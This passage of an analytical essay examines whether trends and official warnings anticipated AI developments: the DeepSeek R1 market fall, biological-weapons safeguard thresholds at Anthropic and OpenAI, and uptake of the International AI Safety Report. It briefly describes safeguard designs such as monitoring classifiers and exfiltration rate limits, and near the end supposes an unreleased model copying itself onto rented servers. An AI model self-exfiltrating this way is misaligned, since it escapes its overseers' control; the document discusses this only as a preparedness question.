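The usual explanation is that DeepSeek had shown how to train a strong model with far less computing power, so AI companies would need fewer chips. The pattern of losses fits this well. Taboga reports that the main US semiconductor index fell 9.1%, while Amazon and Meta, which buy huge numbers of chips, rose slightly. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US firms highly exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to less exposed ones. Investors still had confidence in AI as a whole and seem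 to have expected cheaper models to help the firms that use them.

However, cheaper training doesn't necessarily lead companies to buy fewer chips. Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that efficiency gains usually lead AI companies to spend more, because each dollar of computing then buys a better model. Spending on computing for AI had risen more than a thousandfold while training became steadily more efficient. Epoch AI conceded that spending on computers in general stopped growing as a share of the US economy after 2000, so its argument depends on AI continuing to find valuable new uses. The argument has held up so far. By Taboga's figures, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion in early 2026. Part of the fall in share prices may therefore reflect investors misjudging chip demand, a mistake that accurate tracking of AI capabilities would not have prevented.

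Contagion is another possibility, since investors who see others selling may sell too without any view about DeepSeek. The number of Nvidia shares traded rose from 235 million on the Friday to 819 million on the Monday. By Tuesday, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) was reporting a view on Wall Street that the reaction was overdone. The shares regained about 9% that day, less than half of what they had lost. Contagion would produce a quick partial recovery, but so would investors reading arguments like Epoch AI's overnight.

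### Was R1 on trend?

DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions that American companies were spending measure different things, though many people compared them. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 2.66 million chip-hours, which cost $5.3 million at $2 an hour, and that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million more. That total leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion.

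Two relevant trends had been published before R1. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, summarised in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), found that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability fell about threefold each year. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's estimate that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) later found that the price of a given test performance falls five- to tenfold a year. The last column below is calculated from these trends, except in the second row, which gives Amodei's own verdict.

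| Measure | Trend | DeepSeek's result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Falls 3 times a year | V3 matched Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with a tenth of the computing power, 5 months later | 20 months ahead |
| Cost of training | Falls about 4 times a year (Amodei's guess) | V3 cost about $6 million; a better Anthropic model, trained 9–12 months before Amodei wrote, cost "a few $10M's" | On trend at best |
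| Lag of open models | About 12 months | R1 matched o1-preview, the first version of o1, after 4.3 months | 8 months ahead |
| Price to users | Falls 5–10 times a year | R1 was 27 times cheaper than o1-preview, 4.3 months later | 13–20 months ahead |

The first two rows differ mainly because they compare V3 with different models. Llama 3.1 405B was probably inefficient for its date, which makes V3 look better. Epoch AI's analysts considered V3 impressive but not highly unusual. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He reasoned that a year of normal progress should cut costs fourfold and that V3 was worse by perhaps a factor of two, so a model costing eight times less would have been "totally normal". Amodei had commercial reasons to play down a rival and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China. But if his fourfold figure is replaced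 with the published threefold trend, the expected cost reduction is still sixfold, which leaves V3 close to trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to $40 million.

The trend in the first row is also disputed. Using models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI estimates that the computing power later companies need to catch up with earlier ones falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, V3 was two to five months ahead of the trend rather than 20. But MIRI's recalculation appeared in December 2025 and covers the period in which DeepSeek released V3 and R1, so nobody could have used it to judge those models at the time.

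R1's low price is weaker evidence of a technical advance than it seems. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's prices to OpenAI's large profit margins, while DeepSeek sold access at close to cost.

The short lag is better evidence that R1 itself came early. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Amodei plausibly suggests that companies had only just begun training models to reason, so a small budget was enough to catch up. By contrast, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts V3 almost 10 months behind the closed models, the widest gap on its chart. Comparing only countries, Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies. It later calculated that China's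 lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

R1 was therefore close to trend in training efficiency, but as an open model catching up at reasoning, it arrived well ahead of trend. Someone who had read the estimate of a one-year lag in November 2024 would have expected an open rival to o1-preview around September 2025, so R1 might have surprised them more than if they hadn't read it. Neither of the earlier trends indicated which country the rival would come from. Amodei thought R1's Chinese origin was the real news, since no Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs before.

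### What American officials said

President Trump called DeepSeek's breakthrough a "wake-up call" on the day of the fall. *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (Mintz, 2025) reports that by 30 January he had also threatened tariffs on imported chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that the United States could not be complacent. Fortune (2025) reported on 28 January that Sacks also thought the episode proved Trump right to rescind President Biden's AI safety rules, since he believed China had no similar restrictions. Fortune pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive ones. Sacks also suggested that DeepSeek might have copied American models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers.

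*China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (Seddiq) quotes two senators. Ted Cruz, a Republican, blamed Biden's AI policies for holding the country back. Mark Warner, a Democrat, had ideas for changing the limits on chip exports and said that DeepSeek "opens a lot of questions".

Most of these speakers seem to have used R1 to support positions they already held. Sacks and Cruz cited it as a reason to reject Biden's policies, which they already opposed, while Amodei cited it as a reason to strengthen the export limits that Biden had introduced. If R1 had forced people to rethink, some of them should have changed their positions. Trump's "wake-up call" and Warner's open questions come closer to admitting surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin may still be right that R1 shocked the US policy community, since a surprised politician can also make use of an event, but the public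 statements aren't strong evidence for it.

According to Taboga, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems on 4 February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. These measures were meant to stop official data from reaching a company subject to Chinese law, and a government could have adopted them without being surprised by R1's abilities. A US bill introduced in June 2025 to bar federal agencies from using AI from adversary countries had not passed by August 2026.

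Tighter chip controls would be a more direct response to R1. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Amodei had wanted banned in his essay. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. R1 may have influenced the decision, but that reason would have applied without it.

### Kimi K3, eighteen months later

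Chinese companies released other strong open models later in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but none set off a comparable fall in Nvidia's shares. The next large market reaction followed the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Taboga compared that reaction with the one to R1.

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
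| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | Not available | −35.1% |

The broad market fell just as far the second time, so investors had not simply become used to Chinese releases. But Nvidia fell much less. Its abnormal return (its return minus the S&P 500's) was about −3.1%, compared with −15.5% for R1. The comparison is rough because the July figures cover two trading days instead of one, and fighting between the United States and Iran was escalating then.

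Nvidia's shareholders may have learned from R1 that cheaper models don't reduce demand for chips. But Kimi K3 gave them little reason to worry about demand anyway, because Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens and didn't claim that its training was unusually cheap. Taboga interprets the release as news of another credible competitor, which would explain why other Chinese AI companies lost the most. Zhipu AI's shareholders had seen R1 and everything that followed it, but a new Chinese model still cut the value of their shares by a third in two days.

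The clearest change was in speed. Prices took a week to move in January 2025 but moved at once in July 2026, when investors were already watching Chinese laboratories closely. Trackers may have helped, but after losing $589 billion in a day, investors would have started watching even if nobody had published a trend line.

The political response also changed. Eight days after Kimi K3's release, a large group of American technology firms, including most US AI laboratories, published an open letter defending open models. R1 had already made it common knowledge that Chinese companies could build strong models, so any calm officials showed in 2026 could have come from R1 rather than from early-warning efforts.

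## Biological-weapons thresholds: whether safeguards were ready when models reached them

Unlike investors, who had no plan for a model like DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic and OpenAI had each written down what they would do if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 each company began treating a new model as if it had that capability. The decision makers here are the companies' leaders, and dated documents show roughly how much notice they had.

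### How thresholds work

A company with a threshold policy defines a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and commits to adding stated safeguards before releasing a model that has it. Anthropic's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons. Reaching the threshold triggers a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a model reaches the company's equivalent level, "High", if it can give meaningful help that enables novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats.

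The companies can't test for this directly, because they can't let volunteers try to build a weapon. They use substitutes, such as written questions, harmless laboratory problems and long sessions in which specialists probe the model. The results are uncertain, so Anthropic's policy is meant to require stronger protections before anyone has proof of danger. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it explained that a model needs these protections unless the company has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

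Anthropic's ASL-3 is designed to prevent misuse and theft. Separate AI models monitor what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to prevent theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a very large model slow to copy. OpenAI uses similar content filters, along with human review and account suspensions.

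### The study of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment that could serve as a "tripwire", signalling when a model needs more caution and testing. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, it randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet and half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

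GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. The experts may have gained more because their version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". But a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's conclusion, like a similar one from the research organisation RAND, might overstate the results.

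OpenAI's tripwire had no agreed threshold. The company tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, and on almost every question more people reached it with GPT-4 than without it, but OpenAI said it was uncertain how large an effect would be meaningful. For security reasons, the version of GPT-4 that participants used could not browse the web. In outside biological tests a year and a half later, ChatGPT agent's main advantage over earlier models was in searching and combining online sources.

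In December 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still described research on the subject as early-stage and often speculative.

### Warnings and activations in 2025

The companies' warnings became more specific in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary protections on 24 February, but acknowledged that models in the near future might need ASL-3. It then decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, even if tests had not yet shown that they were necessary. According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 on 22 May.

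OpenAI's first specific warning came one day after Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) lists the system's weapons risk as medium, but the full report contains the "on the cusp" warning about novices mentioned earlier. On 18 June, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High, which Axios reported the same day in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company's head of safety systems expected this of o3's successors. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High.

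| Company | Warning | Release under stronger safeguards | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 February 2025: future models may need ASL-3 | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 87 days |
| OpenAI | 25 February 2025: models "on the cusp" | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 142 days |
| OpenAI | 18 June 2025: upcoming models expected to reach High | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 29 days |

These figures are minimums for the companies' own leaders, who see test results before the public does. OpenAI runs biological tests while a model is still in training, and by 18 June it was probably already testing the product it released 29 days later. Officials without private access had to rely on the public dates.

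Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long preparation takes. Anthropic had published research on its filters by January 2025, and before releasing Opus 4 it paid outsiders to attack them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI put early versions of its safeguards on o3, which it still rated below High, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review. Both companies therefore had protections ready to switch on, which a company starting from nothing could hardly have built in 29 days.

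### Lead time compared with reactions

Reactions are even weaker evidence of surprise here than in the DeepSeek episode, because the policies had fixed them in advance. Anthropic would have activated ASL-3 whether Opus 4 surprised its leaders or they had expected it for a year. Lead time comes from the dates of two documents, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It also measures the time to prepare that a good warning should provide.

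However, a vague warning can have a long lead time. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported researchers' fears of AI-aided bioterrorism 23 months before Anthropic released Opus 4. OpenAI published its GPT-4 experiment more than 17 months before it released ChatGPT agent. A company could not have learned from either publication which model would need stronger filters. A warning should count only if its recipient could have acted on it, and deciding which warnings qualify takes judgement. For OpenAI, counting from February instead of June makes the lead time almost five times as long.

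### What biosecurity experts expected

While the companies were preparing, outside experts expected much slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They made their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh.

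One question was about when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, built this test from 322 practical problems in virology experiments, and removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The median respondent expected AI to do this after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then had teams of virologists take the test, and found that o3, released in April 2025, already matched the best team.

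The milestone therefore came within months of the survey, about five years or more before the median date. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so an early version existed while the experts were answering. The median respondent must have put the chance of success by April 2025 below 50%, so the result was more than one bit of surprise.

The experts could not have consulted a published trend, because SecureBio had not yet released the test. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, later compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the test's text-only questions had risen more than fourfold over that period.

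The experts had also given a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. This suggests that news of the milestone should have raised their estimates a great deal. But when the institute surveyed a different group of superforecasters and experts later in 2025, after o3 had met the milestone, their median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3%. The two groups may have disagreed, or many in the second may not have known about o3's result. People may also overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds.

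In February 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly warning that their next models might cross a biological-weapons threshold, while most of the experts expected a related milestone after 2030. The threshold and the milestone differ, but the contrast suggests that testing reduced surprise mainly for people who saw the results.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A company can avoid a late alarm by moving its threshold. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, 93 days before it released ChatGPT agent. The earlier definition of High included help for experts, but the revised one covers only help for novices. The change probably made no difference to ChatGPT agent, the first High launch, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that outside experts found no significant help with designing new threats.

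OpenAI's classification of o3 raises a more serious doubt. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. It outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Two months after releasing o3, OpenAI still placed it below its High threshold. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that companies are starting to set their thresholds so high that a real virologist might not be concerning enough to meet them.

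If o3 should have counted as High, OpenAI activated its full safeguards 92 days late, although early versions of those safeguards were already running on o3. An outsider can't tell from test scores whether o3 reached the threshold, because the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. So OpenAI both sets the threshold and decides when a model has reached it.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the safeguards. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High-level security controls in place, and adds that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim that it had. Another post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, notes that these policies are voluntary. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but the policy it updated eight days before releasing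 Opus 4 did not publicly define ASL-4.

Still, both companies took on extra burdens before their own tests clearly required them to. Had they adjusted their thresholds purely for convenience, they would have kept both models just below the line. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much of its outside testing.

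### Precaution without proof

Neither company showed that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and said it might later remove them. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but reasoned that several small improvements together could move a model past the threshold.

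The improvement in ChatGPT agent was small. On OpenAI's virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. But they found that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

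A later experiment suggests that mid-2025 models may have been below the threshold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete harmless laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

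Before seeing the results, the median forecaster predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. This time the forecasters overestimated AI, and the virologists' median of 40% for the AI group was furthest off. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it.

The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because its percentages correspond to only about four successes with AI and five without. By contrast, non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several written biology benchmarks in a study that Scale AI ran with SecureBio and university researchers. Models in mid-2025 seem to have been much better at answering questions about laboratory work than at helping beginners do it.

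The 2025 activations may therefore have been false alarms about what novices could do, but they still followed the rules. Anthropic's policy applies when the company can't confidently place a model below the threshold. Not every model met that condition. Anthropic had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it judged Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with Opus 4, to be well short of the threshold. The lead times in the table end when each company stopped ruling out the danger. It is still unknown when a model could first have given a novice enough help, or whether any could by then.

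### Whether a developer can be surprised

A company, unlike a government, can delay its model's release until the safeguards are ready, so having them ready on launch day does not prove that it saw the capability coming. To tell whether the company prepared early or postponed the launch, an evaluator would need the original launch schedule and a record of when work on each safeguard began. Anthropic's decision to start preparing after Claude 3.7 Sonnet is some evidence of foresight, but the account comes from the company itself.

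Developers can nevertheless be wrong about their own models. When SecureBio tested existing models, it did not expect to find that AI had already begun to surpass virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist, but SecureBio published the result only in April 2025, after the capability had been available for about 14 months. Although Google had built the model, it could not know at release how the model would do on a test that did not yet exist.

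Test results can also surprise a company that expects progress. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic had already prepared stronger protections, so it could be ready for the general risk even if the details surprised it.

### What governments did

There is little evidence that these warnings changed what governments did. American officials were already concerned about the risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, 19 months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. On 5 May 2025, President Trump called for a revision of those rules in an order mainly about dangerous research on pathogens. He issued it 17 days before Anthropic released Opus 4 and 44 days before OpenAI's June notice, so neither can have prompted it. The companies' February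 warnings came early enough to influence the order, but no public record connects them to it.

The White House's AI Action Plan is a better candidate. It noted that AI could be misused to make pathogens, and proposed that federally funded research institutions use only DNA suppliers that screen their customers and orders. The plan was published on 23 July 2025, six days after ChatGPT agent was released, but Trump had commissioned it in January. The companies' warnings may have influenced its drafting, and so may years of earlier advice from biosecurity experts.

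The warnings reached some officials. OpenAI said in June that it was working closely with the American and British testing institutes, and a California State Assembly committee's website has undated slides that present the virology test. The slides show that legislators had access to the information, but not what they believed before or whether they acted on it.

Governments also need longer to prepare than companies do. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study estimated the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A company can switch on a filter it has already built, but 29 days is far too short to pass and enforce a screening law.

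In August 2026, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* described the American public health sector as "hollowed-out" and warned that the country would not be ready for a lethal human-made pathogen. This lack of readiness is weak evidence that early warnings failed, since cuts made for other reasons could have outweighed any preparations those warnings prompted.

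## The International AI Safety Report: whether official warnings reached the people who decide

Anthropic and OpenAI published their warnings about biological weapons across various safety reports and company announcements, where officials could easily miss them. The International AI Safety Report gathers such evidence in one place for governments. Ninety-six experts contributed to its first full edition, published in January 2025. Governments had asked for the report and helped choose its advisers, so it had a better chance of reaching decision makers than any forecasting tournament.

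### Where a warning can fail

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes grading a warning on three dimensions instead of calling it a success or a failure. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat correctly and early enough, the process dimension covers whether their warning reached someone able to act, and the political dimension covers whether that person took it seriously. Each dimension has five grades, from complete failure to full success. A government can do well on the political dimension without acting if it considered the warning and rejected it on its merits.

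Ikani's case of COVID-19 in Britain shows how failures on different dimensions add up. Officials had long ranked a pandemic among the country's top risks, and a 2016 exercise found that Britain was not ready for a severe one. But planners expected influenza. The 2018 national risk assessment gave an influenza pandemic an impact score of five out of five and newly identified infectious diseases only three. Ikani grades this combination of a correct general warning and wrong details as a significant failure.

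The process was worse. Scientific advice reached ministers without a clear structure, departments did not share basic data, and too few people challenged the idea of letting the virus spread in a managed way. Ministers then delayed measures because they worried about the economy and the public's reaction. The grades for Ikani's other two cases are more uneven.

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
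|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as seen by the EU | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

By 2015, American intelligence agencies knew that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's network. When an FBI agent phoned the committee that September, the switchboard transferred him to a help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, a month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. Better analysis would not have helped. By contrast, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their EU colleagues in person before Russia annexed Crimea, but other governments dismissed such warnings as hawkish.

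### The January 2025 edition and the year that followed

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) says that its contributors disagreed about the pace of AI progress, and that further advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". It is more specific about what models could already do. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described what had changed since the report. The table combines its figures with SecureBio's virology result.

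| Area | January 2025 edition | What followed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Models had reached expert level in some tests of science and programming | Best score on a test of PhD-level science questions rose from about 75% to 85%; time horizons rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours by August |
| Cyber | Models could do hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, and had found a previously unknown flaw with human help | Success at writing working attacks on known flaws rose from below 10% to almost 30%; GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws |
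| Biology | A model sometimes planned biological weapons better than experts with internet access, but real attempts still needed substantial expertise and resources | o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models as a precaution |

The January edition was right about the direction in all three areas, and it identified a main source of the gains in reasoning, which was letting a model use more computing power on each problem. Its caution about biology has held up so far, since novices with mid-2025 models did no better in the laboratory than novices with only the internet.

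The edition was much less useful on the pace of progress, because its range, from slow to extremely rapid, excluded almost nothing. It could still have helped a reader who expected slow progress. Suppose a minister gave only a 5% chance to anything faster than slow progress, then read the report and decided that slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress were equally likely. The minister's surprise at faster progress would fall from 4.3 bits to 0.6. But a minister who had started at 90% would become less confident, and their surprise would rise from 0.15 bits to 0.6.

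Some of the progress described in the October article also predated 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best FrontierMath score had risen from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. OpenAI had already announced a score of 25% for o3 in December 2024, and a chart in the January edition showed o3's results.

### Updates between annual editions

The main text of the January edition considers only evidence published before 5 December 2024, so it does not cover o3, which OpenAI announced about two weeks later. Bengio added a chair's note explaining that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the contributors wrote their risk assessments.

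This note is good evidence of surprise, because Bengio wrote it within weeks of the event. But he is a researcher, so we can't infer from his note what any minister had expected.

Governments then waited about nine months for the next instalment. An official who relied only on the report would have learned about three months late that OpenAI had activated its stronger biological safeguards in July.

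Two "Key Updates" share the main title *International AI Safety Report 2025* (both Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The first appeared in October and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management.

Bengio and colleagues argued in their article that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, and that people get used to each advance so quickly that it is hard to judge how fast AI is improving. In January, reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October millions of people used them every day. Officials who have got used to a new ability may forget that they once doubted it, much like the people in Fischhoff's experiments, so dated updates are useful records of what experts thought at the time.

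The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), came out in February 2026 and covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel. The narrower scope may make the warnings easier to find, but the main report still appears only once a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy or security in the late 2020s. It recommends tracking several indicators in real time, including time horizons and how much AI researchers rely on AI in their work.

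### Evidence that anyone used the report

The January edition reached governments. Thirty of them, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel included a US Commerce Department official, an official from the European AI Office and the chief scientific adviser of the British ministry responsible for AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute ran the secretariat, and the British and French ministers for AI signed a joint foreword.

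The report had a far better start than INTCEN's paper on the Arab world, which few people received. However, the panel members advise decision makers, and most don't make the decisions. Ministers' staff often draft forewords, so a minister's signature does not prove that the minister read the report. In the United States, President Trump took office the same month and brought in new leadership at the Commerce Department, so officials who knew the report may have left just as it came out.

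Some evidence suggests that the International AI Safety Report influenced law. In June 2025, a report on frontier AI commissioned by California's governor cited the January edition, and the state adopted its AI safety law, SB 53, that September. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the January edition's lead writer, also led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They could have brought the safety report's findings into the code without citing it.

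Other laws and bills address some of the report's concerns, but their drafters may have got those concerns elsewhere. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) connects SB 53 and a US Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, with policymakers' growing attention to losing control of AI. The safety report's January edition covered that risk, but so did the open letters of 2023. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon study and prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

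American lawmakers had already heard about AGI from RAND's Jim Mitre. According to The Washington Times (2025), Mitre asked in March 2025 what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers. His warning may have had more effect than the International AI Safety Report, or neither may have had any.

Citations may prove little, because officials often cite reports to support decisions they have already made. A warning that nobody cites may still have made officials less surprised, because they can read a report or hear its findings in a briefing without citing it. Only a warning that never reached them, directly or second-hand, can be ruled out as having had this effect.

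Whether officials cite a report is therefore weak evidence of whether it changed their minds. Suppose officials cite half of the reports that change their minds and a quarter of those that don't. If the initial chance that a particular report changed an official's mind is 30%, finding a citation raises it to 46%, while finding none lowers it to 22%. A citation would be stronger evidence if it appeared before a capability jump and came with a changed estimate, such as a higher likelihood in a national risk register.

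### Risk registers and unused forecasts

A national risk register is a government's list of the most serious threats to the country, ranked by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Britain's register classes AI as a chronic risk (a long-running pressure) rather than an acute one (which could cause a sudden emergency). The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

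The likelihood limit probably excludes few of the AI risks that worry experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, experts estimated that AI as good as the best virologists would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, about 1,200 times the limit. That estimate was for the whole world, but even a small British share of the risk would be well above the limit.

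The two-year limit is a bigger problem because it depends on forecasts of timing. A few months before o3 matched the best virologists, an assessor who trusted that study's median forecast would have left out any risk that depended on AI doing so.

The British government helped produce the International AI Safety Report, but its own risk register still lists AI as a slow-moving problem, so the register isn't evidence that officials took up the report's warnings. It doesn't prove that they ignored the report either. The 2025 register came out in the same month as the report's first full edition, and officials may have had good reasons for the classification.

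Mengesha and colleagues argue that forecasts and scenarios about AI go unused because nobody turns them into a list of things a government must be able to do. For example, even without knowing how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself onto rented servers, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would have to shut the servers down.

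In 2026 the government tested 23 of its emergency-response capabilities and separately published scenarios for AI in 2030. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the test lacked a set of AI scenarios, and the published scenarios did not lead to a list of capabilities. In their own pilot, they rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list and judged that 12 would need preparation before a crisis. They treat this result as provisional because they rated so few capabilities, each at most twice.

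*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers a different explanation. Officials have historically underused forecasts partly because a forecast rarely shows how their decisions would change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new policy would make it 10%. The RAND report has three main recommendations for officials:

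- **Plan for a range of scenarios.** Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and could do the same for very fast AI progress.
- **Decide in advance what would change the plan.** One possible trigger is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks. Another is AI doing more than half of AI research.
- **Ask for conditional forecasts.** These estimate how AI would develop under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

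The first recommendation could make surprise harder to measure, because planners who prepare for every scenario don't have to say how likely they think each one is. The second would help, because a written trigger is a dated record that a government considered a development possible, and evaluators could check whether the government responded when it happened.

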